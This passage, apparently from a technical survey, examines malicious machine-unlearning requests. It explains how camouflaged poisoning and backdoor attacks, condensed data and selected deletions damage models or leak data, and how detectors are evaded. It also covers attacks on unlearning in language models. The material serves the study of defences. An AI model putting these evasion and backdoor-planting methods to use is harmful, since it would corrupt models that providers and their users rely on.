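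*TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a different kind of filter, shows why such a test matters. The filter detects poisoned training data that combines images and text, and it was tested against attackers who know how it works. It still lowered the success rate of adapted versions of two attacks to 9% or less. For a third attack, the attacker made the wording of the poisoned text less repetitive. The share of poisoned examples that the filter caught then fell from 100% to 12.67%. Without the filter, the same change raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 34%.

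## Detecting planted data by how the model responds

Planted data passes a membership check because it was in the training set. But the trained model may respond oddly to planted examples, and the provider can test for this. Such tests target camouflaged poisoning, an attack that Di, Douglas and colleagues introduced in *Hidden Poison* (2022).

### Poison that cancels out

The attacker contributes poisoned examples along with mitigation examples, which Di and colleagues call camouflages, and later asks the provider to delete only the mitigation examples. In their version, the poison is meant to make the model mislabel one particular photograph, the target. The mistake appears once the provider retrains without the mitigation examples.

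Camouflage lets the model pass inspection before release and lets the attacker choose when the harm begins. Di and colleagues imagine a social network that automatically filters indecent pictures. The attacker wants the filter to allow one picture of a politician, and sends the deletion request shortly before an election.

In the simplest case, the cancellation is exact. Suppose there are two labels, +1 and −1, the model computes a score $f(x)$, and the loss is $-y\,f(x)$. For every poisoned example $(x,y)$, the attacker adds a mitigation example $(x,-y)$, which is the same picture with the opposite label. Together they add

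$$-y\,f(x)+y\,f(x)=0$$

to the training loss, whatever the weights are, so training proceeds as if neither existed. Deleting the mitigation example leaves $-y\,f(x)$ behind.

A provider could catch this version by searching for pictures that appear with both labels. Di and colleagues' main method therefore uses different pictures for poisoning and mitigation, all correctly labelled, and changes no colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They use Gradient Matching, one of the attacks that Yang and colleagues tested against EPIC, to give the poisoned pictures a gradient close to the target's with the attacker's label, and the mitigation pictures a gradient close to the target's with the true label. The target's two gradients point in exactly opposite directions in a two-class model with a single score, but not necessarily in a model with more classes, where the cancellation is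 only approximate.

Di and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, using 300 poisoned and 300 mitigation pictures and unlearning by retraining from scratch. The poison worked in four of five trials, and in three of those four the mitigation pictures had restored the correct label beforehand. Test accuracy changed by less than half a point. With MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the whole attack worked in only one of five trials. The samples are small, but an attacker can test the attack privately and submit only a version that works. This testing requires computing gradients on a trained model, which many attackers won't be able to do.

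### Why the request looks clean

In one trial, the target was a deer, the poisoned pictures were birds, and the mitigation pictures were other deer. Suppose the attacker asks the provider to delete one of the mitigation pictures.

The attacker originally contributed the altered file, so its hash is on the provider's list, and any record of who contributed it also matches. If the provider looks up the stored original, it finds the same altered picture, which a person would see as a deer labelled "deer".

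Outlier tests may not help either. In one successful attack, Di and colleagues measured how far the planted images lay from the rest of their class in feature space. The distances were distributed much like those of clean images.

Searching the request for poison would also fail, because the deer helps the model label the target correctly. The harmful pictures are the birds, which nobody has asked to delete.

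### Uncertain predictions

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to hide a backdoor. In one version of the attack, based on the older BadNets backdoor, the trigger is a white square in the corner of a picture. Both the poisoned and the mitigation pictures have the square, but the poisoned ones have the attacker's label and the mitigation ones have their true labels. In another version, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen picture and its near copies, and the poisoned and mitigation pictures are all noisy copies of that picture.

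With 300 poisoned and 100 mitigation pictures on CIFAR-10, the white square produced the attacker's label 0.5% of the time before any deletion. The rate rose to 5% after the provider deleted half of the mitigation pictures and to 78% after it deleted all of them. Zhang and colleagues ran two existing backdoor scanners on the models before deletion. One gave an average score of about half its alarm threshold, and the other had an AUROC of 0.469, slightly worse than chance.

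A provider could scan the model again after every request, once the backdoor is active, but this takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues instead test the submitted examples before unlearning them. They reason that the poisoned and mitigation examples pull the model in opposite directions, so it never fits the mitigation examples well. The model should therefore be less confident in its predictions on them than on clean training examples.

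They measure this uncertainty with the Gini impurity:

$$G(x)=1-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c(x)^2$$

where $P_c(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, and $C$ is the number of classes. Suppose that there are three classes and the model gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The impurity is 1 − (0.9604 + 0.0001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.04. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.58. The provider flags an example if its impurity exceeds a threshold.

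The formula doesn't use the example's label. If a mitigation picture shows a dog and the model assigns a 98% probability to "airplane", the impurity is still about 0.04, and the picture passes. The ordinary training loss would be very high, so a provider could check that as well.

### Disagreement among sub-models

For providers that use SISA, Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the sub-models trained on the different shards. They compute the standard deviation of the probabilities that the sub-models give to the example's true class. They call this measure "similarity", although a high value means the sub-models disagree.

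Each mitigation example sits in only one shard. The sub-model trained on that shard may have learned the example's label, but the others were trained on poisoned examples that resemble it and may predict a different class. For example, five sub-models might assign its true class probabilities of 0.95, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.31. For a typical clean picture, the probabilities might be 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

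An honest user with an unusual photograph could produce the first pattern too, because only the sub-model trained on it could have memorised it. Zhang and colleagues used randomly chosen training examples as their honest requests, so their results don't show how often this would happen in practice.

The table gives the AUROC of both detectors against the white-square attack before the provider deletes anything. GTSRB contains pictures of German traffic signs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

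| Dataset | Uncertainty, 1 shard | Uncertainty, 5 shards | Disagreement, 3 shards | Disagreement, 5 shards | Disagreement, 9 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.829 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
| GTSRB | 0.836 | 0.645 | 0.809 | 0.763 | 0.698 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.789 | 0.856 | 0.820 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.818 | 0.774 |

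Across all the shard settings Zhang and colleagues tried, the disagreement test had an average AUROC of 0.812. Uncertainty worked better against the attack on a single picture. With one shard, its AUROC was at least 0.865, and 12 of 20 measurements gave a perfect score of 1. However, each attack involved at most 15 mitigation examples, so a perfect score is less impressive than it would be in a large test.

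Both detectors got worse as the number of shards grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sub-model with less clean data fits its mitigation examples more closely, which makes it less uncertain about them. Sub-models with less data also generalise worse, so they disagree more about clean pictures. But sharding makes the attack harder too. With nine shards on CIFAR-10, the attacker needed 1,500 poisoned and 1,000 mitigation pictures instead of 300 and 100. Sharding also lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 78.4%.

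Detection usually improved as the attack went on. With three shards, the AUROC of the disagreement test on MNIST rose from 0.883 to 0.986 once the provider had deleted 80% of the mitigation examples. A late warning could still be useful because, in the experiments without sharding, the first half of the deletions raised the backdoor's success rate by an average of 10 points, and the second half raised it by 72.

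### When malicious requests are rare

Zhang and colleagues tested equal numbers of clean and mitigation examples. A real provider might receive 1,000 honest examples for each malicious one.

Calculating the number of false alarms from an AUROC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores of honest and mitigation examples both follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.812 means that the centres of the curves are 1.25 standard deviations apart. The table applies this to 100,000 honest examples and 100 mitigation examples at four possible thresholds.

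| Honest examples flagged | Mitigation examples flagged | Share of flagged examples that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 14 | 1.4% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 35 | 0.7% |
| 20,000 (20%) | 66 | 0.3% |
| 51,000 (51%) | 90 | 0.2% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the provider misses about two thirds of the mitigation examples, and a reviewer has to check about 144 flagged examples to find one malicious example. If mitigation and honest examples were equally common, 87% of the examples flagged at the same threshold would be malicious. To catch nine in ten mitigation examples, the provider would have to flag half of what honest users submit.

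The provider could catch more attackers by averaging the scores of all the examples a user asks to delete, instead of judging each example separately. Under the same assumptions, and if the scores are independent, averaging ten examples would let the provider catch 95% of attackers instead of 14% at a 1% false-alarm rate. But one person's photographs tend to resemble one another, so an honest user with unusual pictures could get ten high scores. An attacker could also spread the requests over several accounts.

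### Mitigation examples that the model fits well

The uncertainty test works only if the model is uncertain about the mitigation examples, and an attacker can reduce that uncertainty by contributing more of them. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) uses five mitigation examples for each poisoned one. They are made by adding faint random noise to pictures that contain the trigger and keeping the true labels, which requires no access to any model. With a small checkerboard as the trigger, the mitigation examples reduced the backdoor's success rate before unlearning from at least 99% to between 8% and 19% on four datasets.

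Suppose that a model can't distinguish the poisoned pictures from the mitigation pictures, and that its probabilities match how often each label appeared on them in training. With one mitigation picture for each poisoned one, it gives the true label and the attacker's label a probability of 1/2 each, so the impurity is 0.5. With five, the probabilities are 5/6 and 1/6, and the impurity is only 0.28, but the attacker has to make a larger unlearning request.

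An attacker can also design the mitigation examples so that the model fits them. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) train one network to create faint triggers and another to create mitigation pictures that suppress them, while simulating the provider's training and unlearning. Every picture keeps its true label. They also optimise the mitigation pictures so that the model classifies them correctly. The loss for this also rewards confidence, so it should lower the Gini impurity. They tested other defences but not Zhang and colleagues' detectors, so the claim that these pictures would pass is only a prediction.

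On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training pictures and used another 3% for mitigation. They then asked to delete 250 mitigation pictures, all contributed by the attacker. The trigger's success rate rose from 9–14% to 87–89%, depending on the unlearning method. With first-order unlearning, accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 93% to 83%. A provider would notice this drop, but Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the same number of clean pictures did comparable damage, so the drop doesn't identify an attack.

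Di and colleagues' altered deer pictures might also pass. They have correct labels and no trigger, and no poisoned picture with a different label resembles them. The model may well be confident about them, although nobody appears to have published a test of this.

### A forget set with no trigger in it

In the attack from *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, the attacker adds a nearly invisible pattern to some pictures of the class they want the model to predict, and to some pictures of other classes (the mitigation pictures), without changing any labels. Because the pattern appears with several different labels, the model links it only weakly to the target class. The attacker then asks the provider to unlearn the mitigation pictures but submits them without the pattern, so the request contains none of the planted pictures.

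Unlearning these pictures weakens the model's ability to recognise what they show, whether or not the pattern is present. The link between the pattern and the target class remains, because the request included no pictures from that class. When the model next receives a picture with the pattern, it has less evidence to weigh against that link, so it tends to predict the target class.

The attack requires more than an ordinary user could do. The attacker poisons about 5% of the training data, which would be 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10, and trains a substitute model to design the pattern and choose the pictures. The paper first describes an attacker with access to the clean training set, then a more realistic one who controls one data source and has only some pictures from each class.

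The experiments covered four image datasets and five approximate unlearning methods. Before unlearning, the pattern produced the target label 27% to 28% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was 48% to 94%, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 78% with every method. The rate before unlearning is high for a hidden backdoor, but a provider can't measure it without knowing the pattern.

Some of the effect may come from unlearning methods that remove too much. One method, Fisher forgetting, reduced accuracy on the forget set to 0% on all four datasets. A model retrained without a sample of deer pictures would still recognise many of them as deer. Accuracy of 0% suggests that the method removed an entire class or damaged the model's ability to classify the forget set far more than retraining would.

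Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with other unlearning methods to compare them with their own. They also tried a version that used only pictures certain to be in the training set. PUMA is an approximate method that reweights the remaining data to make up for the deletion. The table shows how often the pattern produced the target label before and after unlearning.

| Unlearning method | Original attack | Training pictures only | Zhao and colleagues' attack |
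|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 14% → 83% | 16% → 77% | 9% → 89% |
| PUMA | 23% → 47% | 21% → 52% | 14% → 87% |
| First-order | 23% → 42% | 21% → 39% | 13% → 88% |

With the approximate methods, the attack is much weaker here than in the original experiments, though Zhao and colleagues had more reason to tune their own attack than a competing one. The SISA result for training pictures is the most worrying because SISA retrains the model, so the attack doesn't depend entirely on approximate methods that forget too much.

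A provider who inspects only the forget set will find no trigger, and a membership check passes if the attacker also contributed the unaltered versions. The uncertainty test is unlikely to help much either. On three of the four datasets, the original model was more accurate on the forget set than on the retain set, so it probably wasn't unusually unsure of those pictures. The danger comes from the combination of these pictures and the marked ones that stay in the training set.

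If the attacker contributed only the marked versions, an exact hash would reject the request. A similarity search might do worse, because it would find a marked picture with its true label and delete that instead. These pictures act as mitigation examples, so deleting enough of them would probably activate the backdoor too.

Defences that examine the whole training set or the model don't depend on what the request contains, but they had mixed results. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* reports that the scanner Neural Cleanse never identified the target class. A filter for suspicious training pictures removed some of the marked pictures but had little effect on the attack. The most successful defence, I-BAU, searches for small input changes that the model is too sensitive to and trains the model to ignore them. With Fisher forgetting on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate from 93%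 to 59%.

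## Requests that use genuine or helpful training data

The hardest malicious requests to detect contain only correctly labelled examples that were in the training set and helped the model learn. These requests pass a membership check and contain no poison or trigger for other tests to find. An attacker can prepare one by contributing unusually useful data and later requesting its removal, or by selecting the ordinary training examples whose removal would most damage the model.

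### Condensed data

In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues study an attacker who contributes condensed data, a few synthetic images that carry the information of many real ones. The attacker later asks the provider to delete exactly those images. The attacker planted these images, but they do no harm while they stay in the training set.

Ma and colleagues make them by distribution matching. They pass real and synthetic images through a neural network $\varphi_\theta$ that turns each image into a list of features. They then adjust the synthetic images to bring the two averages together:

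$$\min_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left\lVert\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\varphi_\theta(x)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\varphi_\theta(m)\right\rVert^2$$

$T$ contains the real images that the attacker knows, and $M$ contains the synthetic ones. The expectation averages over many networks with different weights, so the synthetic images have to match the real ones under many summaries. When Ma and colleagues trained a network on one condensed image per class of CIFAR-10, it reached 28% accuracy, compared with 13% for one real image per class.

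The provider in this study keeps hashes of the training images and rejects any upload that doesn't match. The attacker doesn't know the model or the unlearning method. Ma and colleagues vary only how much of the other training data the attacker has seen. An attacker who colludes with the model's developer has seen all of it, while one who colludes with a few other users has seen between 1% and 10%. An attacker with no accomplices condenses a similar public dataset instead, such as plain handwritten digits when the model learns digits on photographic backgrounds (MNIST-M).

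The table gives test accuracy after the provider unlearns ordinary images and after it unlearns the same number of condensed ones. Amnesiac unlearning, one of the four methods, records how each batch of training data changed the weights, then subtracts the changes that came from the deleted data.

| Training data the attacker has seen | Dataset | Share of data deleted | Amnesiac | Gradient ascent | First-order | Second-order |
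|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 86.0% → 10.3% | 89.4% → 69.8% | 89.3% → 67.4% | 89.6% → 57.5% |
| 2% | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 86.9% → 10.2% | 89.3% → 77.8% | 89.0% → 74.8% | 90.0% → 77.6% |
| None | MNIST-M | 0.33% | 94.1% → 82.5% | 98.5% → 74.9% | 98.4% → 73.5% | 98.2% → 69.3% |
| None | Tiny ImageNet | 1% | 69.7% → 47.7% | 74.3% → 68.3% | 74.3% → 69.0% | 74.0% → 63.3% |

Ma and colleagues summarise the damage as a drop of up to 50% from unlearning at most 1% of the training data. Some of their drops are larger, such as with amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10, which reduces the model to random guessing. With the other methods, the drops are mostly between 10 and 35 points, though two on Tiny ImageNet are only 5 or 6 points.

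The size of the drop varies between experiments. With gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, it was about 20 points in the main results but between 31 and 41 in a separate test with three network designs. In that test, images condensed with one design also worked against the others, which matters because the attacker doesn't know which design the provider uses.

Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the model losing the knowledge condensed into the deleted images. But the real images, which also provide that knowledge, remain in the training set. To show that condensed data does no harm in training, they also trained models without it. On CIFAR-10 these reached 89.7%, compared with 89.5% for the model trained with it. A provider that retrained after the attacker's request would therefore lose almost nothing. The attack exploits approximate methods that remove far more than the deleted images added,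 and Ma and colleagues don't claim that it works against exact unlearning.

### Detector tests on condensed data

Ma and colleagues ran several poisoning detectors on CIFAR-10 training data, and the table gives the percentage of malicious images each detector caught. BadNets and Blend are backdoor attacks with wrong labels, and the label-consistent attack is a backdoor attack with correct labels. STRIP overlays each image with others and flags it if the model's prediction stays unusually certain, because a trigger tends to survive the overlay. SCAn is a statistical test on the network's features.

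| Detector | BadNets | Blend | Label-consistent | Condensed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral score | 100 | 96.5 | 57.5 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 0 |
| STRIP | 100 | 89.2 | 99 | 0 |
| SCAn | 100 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 0 |

Another detector, which trains a separate model with randomised labels to expose poisoned data, also detected none of the condensed images on three datasets. Ma and colleagues plotted the distances, the top singular direction and the QUE scores, and the condensed images overlapped with clean ones whether the plots used pixels or learned features.

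The spectral test's score of zero is worse than chance. The test used 500 condensed images, and the method normally flags 1.5 times as many images as the attacker planted. Flagging 750 of roughly 50,000 images at random would catch about seven of the 500. The condensed images must therefore look more typical than the average clean image. This is expected, because the attacker makes them with distribution matching, which pulls their average to the middle of the class.

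These detectors also look for data that corrupts training, which condensed data doesn't do, so the result is weak evidence about tests designed for unlearning requests. Ma and colleagues did not try the uncertainty test, which images that a model fits confidently would probably pass.

It is harder to predict whether condensed images would pass a medoid test, because distribution matching works on features, not gradients. An older condensation method adjusts the synthetic images until they give the same average gradient as the real ones. If an attacker used that method to make one image per class, each image's gradient should lie near its class average, and the medoid test would probably accept it.

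To see why, suppose the honest gradients in a class all have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Any two of them are about 1.41 apart, but each is about 1 from the class average. A condensed image whose gradient equals that average would be closer to every honest example than any other honest example is. The algorithm would choose it as a medoid and assign many examples to it, so it would not be isolated. Nobody appears to have tested this inference. The attacker would also have to match gradients on networks that resemble the provider's finished model. With ten condensed images per class, only their average gradient has to match.

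Ma and colleagues suggest looking for images that are unusually hard to unlearn. They measured how much they had to change an image before the trained model's loss on it matched the loss of a model that had never seen it. Condensed images needed considerably larger changes than ordinary ones. However, an honest user's unusual photograph may also need a large change if the model had to memorise it, because a model that never saw it would have a much higher loss on it. Ma and colleagues did not compare condensed images with rare ones, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

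### Choosing which genuine examples to delete

An attacker can do damage with genuine training images, so unlearning only stored originals does not rule out an attack. To measure how much the choice of examples matters, Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random forget sets of each size from the CIFAR-10 training data and unlearned each one by gradient ascent. For sets of ten images, the model's error rate on the retain set was 3.8% after unlearning a typical set and 30.9% after unlearning the worst one.

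Small forget sets were the most dangerous. This may be because the provider's update formula multiplies the average gradient of the forget set by a fixed step size. If the gradients are perpendicular to each other and of length 1, the average of ten has length 0.32 and the average of 100 has length 0.1, so ten images would move the weights about three times as far as 100 would.

Picking the worst of 3,000 random sets is a weak attack. Someone who contributed 100 images can choose ten of them in about 17 trillion ways, and an optimiser could search these far better than chance. Honest users can also cause this much damage by accident. A provider that handles another 3,000 random requests of ten images should expect about one to be as harmful as the worst set in the experiment, so damage on that scale doesn't prove malice.

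Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with exact unlearning, using 500 random sets of each size. The choice of images made only a slight difference, and the effect grew with the size of the set instead of shrinking, because retraining without a larger set leaves less data. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* reports results consistent with this. Deleting up to 30% of the training data at random and retraining from scratch barely lowered accuracy on any of three image datasets. With SISA, accuracy declined steadily because each sub-model had less data to begin with.

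Retraining is much less protective against an attacker with a narrow target. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, choose deletions that make the model give one particular test example the attacker's label. Each candidate $p$ gets a weight $\omega_p$ between 0 and 1, and its deletion counts in the simulated update by

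$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\varphi(2\omega_p-1))}$$

where $\varphi$ sets the steepness. With $\varphi=10$, a weight of 0.6 counts as 0.88 of a deletion and a weight of 0.4 as 0.12. After optimising the weights, the attacker asks to delete every example whose weight is at least 0.5.

The table compares the attack success rates of these deletions and randomly chosen ones. Diabetes is a dataset of health survey responses. Unrolling SGD approximately reverses the original training steps.

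| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random | Diabetes, chosen | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 4% | 100% | 8% | 80% |
| Second-order | 6% | 100% | 10% | 82% |
| Unrolling SGD | 4% | 100% | 6% | 78% |
| Amnesiac | 8% | 98% | 4% | 74% |
| SISA | 47% | 74% | 13% | 67% |

SISA retrains on genuine data, so over-removal can't explain its result. A model can change its answer on one example while keeping nearly all of its accuracy, so this result doesn't contradict the slight effect that Huang and colleagues saw. The attacker also doesn't need access to the provider's model. In an easier version of the attack, where any wrong answer counted as a success, deletions chosen using ResNet-18 succeeded 86% of the time on VGG and 75% on MobileNetV2.

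The requests may have to be large, though. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues took 500 to 2,500 of the 5,000 training pictures in a single CIFAR-10 class, or 1% to 5% of the whole training set. Most users would own far fewer pictures than that.

### Harm that belongs to the set

A detector that scores each example separately can miss these attacks. Suppose the provider estimates how much each deletion would raise the loss on the retain set and flags any estimate above 3, on a scale where the estimates for ordinary examples are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker asks to delete 100 examples that each score 1. About one ordinary example in six scores at least that high, so none of them looks unusual. Together, though, they total 100, while the total for 100 random examples averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The harmful and helpful effects of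 an honest request largely cancel, but the attacker chose only examples whose deletion does harm.

Adding up the scores would expose that request, but it doesn't help when examples can substitute for one another. Suppose a classifier gives each new picture the label of the nearest training picture. A new picture sits at 0 on a line, with training pictures of cats at 1 and 2 and a dog at 3. Deleting either cat alone has no effect on the label, so the two effects add up to zero, but deleting both cats changes the label from "cat" to "dog".

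The evidence for neural networks is less clear-cut, but an experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They divided the training data into clusters of similar examples and kept either 10% or 50% of each cluster. Deleting the same number of well-chosen examples did more damage when only 10% had been kept. The harm from deleting an example therefore depends on what other data remains, and cannot be determined from the example alone.

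Zhao and colleagues also give a case in which the deleted examples are random members of one group. They used a version of COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, in which white defendants are the minority. As they deleted more of the white defendants at random, the gap between the model's treatment of black and white defendants widened on two standard measures of fairness. A detector would find nothing odd in any of the deleted records, or in how they were chosen within the group.

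### Timing the requests

The order of deletions can matter as much as which data is deleted. In the cat example, an attacker who owns only the picture at 2 gains nothing by deleting it now. If an honest user later deletes the picture at 1, the attacker can then change the answer with that single deletion.

Zhao and colleagues study when an attacker should interfere with a stream of requests from many people to delete, add or modify data. The attacker wants to move the provider's model towards a target model but incurs a penalty for each request they interfere with, since constant interference would attract attention. The attacker has to decide as each request arrives and can't return to one they let pass. Zhao and colleagues train a policy network to make these decisions. It takes the current model and the incoming request and outputs an action and a probability, and the attacker acts only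 if the probability is at least 0.5.

In streams of 300 requests on three small datasets, interfering with every request steadily moved the model towards the target, while random interference did not. Zhao and colleagues report that the policy achieved nearly the same result by interfering only with selected requests.

This attacker has more power than someone who can only delete their own data. They tamper with other people's requests, adding small changes to new or modified examples. They can also turn a deletion into a modification, so that an altered copy replaces the original. A provider could prevent much of this by authenticating its users' requests. The experiment supports the idea that a few well-timed requests can cause most of the damage, but it does not show how much an attacker could achieve by timing genuine deletions.

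### Deletions that expose other people's data

A sequence of valid deletions can also harm people who made no request. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a service that publishes the exact median of an odd number of salaries, which reveals one person's salary. If someone who earns more than the median deletes their record, the recomputed median (taking the lower of the two middle values) reveals a different person's salary.

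The exact median is not very private even before deletions, so Cohen and colleagues ask whether a task can be safe until deletions begin, and they prove that one exists. A simplified version shows how an attacker can use deletions to get information. A clinic's database contains each patient's name once. The clinic counts the copies of each name and publishes how many names have a count that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has added three copies of every name in town, so each patient's name appears four times and everyone else's appears three times. The published number is therefore 0 and reveals nothing about who is a patient.

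The attacker then deletes two of their copies of "Bob". If Bob is a patient, his name now appears twice, and the recomputed number is 1. If he isn't, it appears once, and the number stays at 0. Deleting the third copy resets the count so that the attacker can ask about someone else.

The clinic could add random noise to the published number. A single noisy answer can satisfy differential privacy, a guarantee that the output depends very little on any one person. But the attacker can ask about large groups of names and combine the answers. With about as many answers as names, the attacker can recover nearly the whole patient list unless the noise is so large that the answers become much less useful.

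This version needs a huge number of contributed records. Cohen and colleagues reduce it by building the questions into the task. They fix $n$ questions in advance and divide them into batches of $t$. The number of dummy records in the database determines which batch the service must answer, so an attacker who owns the dummies can step through all the batches by deleting dummies one at a time. This takes $3kn/t$ dummies, where $k$ is the error allowed in counting them. With $k=10$ and 100 batches, the attacker needs 3,000 dummies, whether the database holds a million people or a billion. In the formal theorem, the number of records the attacker controls must grow with the size of the database, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

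Perfect retraining does not prevent this attack, which relies on the service recomputing the correct answer after each deletion. Checking requests individually would not help either, because every dummy is a real record that its owner is entitled to delete.

The task is artificial, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim that ordinary image classifiers leak this way. They stress that some existing unlearning algorithms are safe by their standard. An algorithm meets it if someone who has only the first published result and the deleted records could simulate every later result. A published sum meets the standard because anyone can subtract a deleted number from it, but the exact median does not.

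The standard covers the whole sequence of results because checking each one separately can miss a leak. Suppose a service first publishes a random string of bits, 0110. After a deletion, it takes the record of someone whose data remains, 1011, flips the bits of the first string wherever that record has a 1, and publishes the result, 1101. Each published string is random on its own, but anyone who compares the two can recover the record.

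### Estimating the joint effect before acting

An operator could test the whole request before carrying it out, most directly by unlearning the set on a copy of the model and measuring what changes. This takes little compute if unlearning is a single step of gradient ascent, but far more if it requires full retraining. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 took 1,782 seconds. At that speed, testing 10,000 requests one after another would take 206 days. An operator that already retrains for each request would need no extra training, because it can keep the retrained model if the test goes well.

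Influence functions offer a cheaper estimate. They predict how the loss on the retain set would change if the provider removed the forget set and retrained:

$$\Delta L_R\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L_R^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in F}\nabla\ell_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\nabla L_R$ is the gradient of the retain loss, $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of a submitted example, and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. Inverting $H$ is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate the product. The estimate is a sum over examples, so it would catch the attacker who picks 100 examples with a score of 1 each, but it could miss the two cats.

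For simple models with a strongly convex loss, the size of a deletion request limits the damage it can do. Zhao and colleagues prove that deleting $|F|$ examples moves the retrained weights by at most $2L|F|/(Mn)$, where $L$ bounds the steepness of the loss, $M$ measures how strongly it curves, and $n$ is the number of training examples. With $L=1$, $M=0.01$ and 50,000 training examples, a request to delete ten moves the weights by at most 0.04. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, because their loss isn't strongly convex.

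All these estimates require data that some providers no longer have. The provider must also decide which requests to test together, because an attacker with several accounts can split a harmful set of deletions into parts that look harmless. Testing all deletions since a certain date as one set would reveal their total effect, but not who caused it.

Choosing what to measure is harder still. Overall accuracy would reveal the condensed-data attack but probably not a change to one chosen example. It would also miss the attack in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, which targets the model's confidence. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* reports that the usual unlearning measurements on clean data give similar results for poisoned and clean models, so they would not reveal the backdoor. A leak like the one Cohen and colleagues describe doesn't lower the model's quality.

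Honest requests also vary in their effects. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy after an honest request to forget ten images had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 for a request of 100. To avoid rejecting honest requests, a provider would have to tolerate the largest drops in accuracy for small requests, which are also the ones where choosing the worst set of images does the most damage under gradient ascent. In language models, *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that a forget set can degrade performance without any malicious intent if it doesn't match what the model has memorised.

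Even a perfect estimate of a request's effect would not justify refusing it. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* assumes that an owner with a duty to delete must do so, even if it dislikes the result. If providers could reject requests with a large effect, people would lose their right to deletion when their data mattered most to the model. In the COMPAS example, the provider would be refusing to let members of a minority withdraw because too few of them are left in the data.

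A joint estimate is more useful for deciding how to delete the data. For condensed data, Ma and colleagues' figures imply that gradient ascent lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 20 points and retraining lowers it by almost nothing, so a provider that noticed the drop in a trial run could honour the request by retraining. For genuine examples chosen to change one prediction, retraining still changes that prediction in most cases, and the retrained model is correct by the usual definition of unlearning.

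## Requests to language models and in federated learning

Researchers developed most of the checks described so far for image classifiers, where every example has a class label and an honest upload should resemble a stored image. Language models have no such classes, and users often write the forget text themselves. In federated learning, many participants train one model together, and the server that combines their updates never sees their data.

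### Text without classes or fixed wording

A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. A training text has no single label, so there is no class centre for an outlier test to use, and no groups within a class for a medoid test. A provider could sort texts by topic instead, but a topic such as "medicine" would cover patient records, textbooks and advertisements, which differ from one another far more than pictures of airplanes do.

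Membership checks can fail because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Suppose the training data include the sentence "Ms Hart lives in Leeds and has asthma", and Ms Hart asks the provider to unlearn "I am an asthmatic from Leeds". A check that compares exact hashes would reject her request, even though the model may have learned the fact she wants removed.

An honest requester may need to submit wordings that the model never saw. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that unlearning methods struggle to hide knowledge when someone asks for it in a different format. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) argues that unlearning should also cover closely related text, and mentions adding every rephrased version to the forget set as one basic approach. An honest request could then consist mostly of text that fails a membership check.

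Looking up the stored original is also harder than for images, because the fact may be spread over many documents. Most unlearning methods for language models therefore rely on the user to supply the forget text. *From Anchors to Supervision* points out that this text is hard to audit and a user could include other people's information in it.

### Harmless words that trigger forgetting

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, study a user who writes the forget text but has no control over the unlearning method. When the provider uses gradient ascent, it minimises

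$$L_f(x,\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each term makes one token less likely after the words that precede it.

Ren and colleagues give the example "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988", a sentence about an invented book. When the model learns not to output "Watermelon" after "The author of", it can associate forgetting only with those harmless words. Later tokens follow a mixture of harmless words and the title, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

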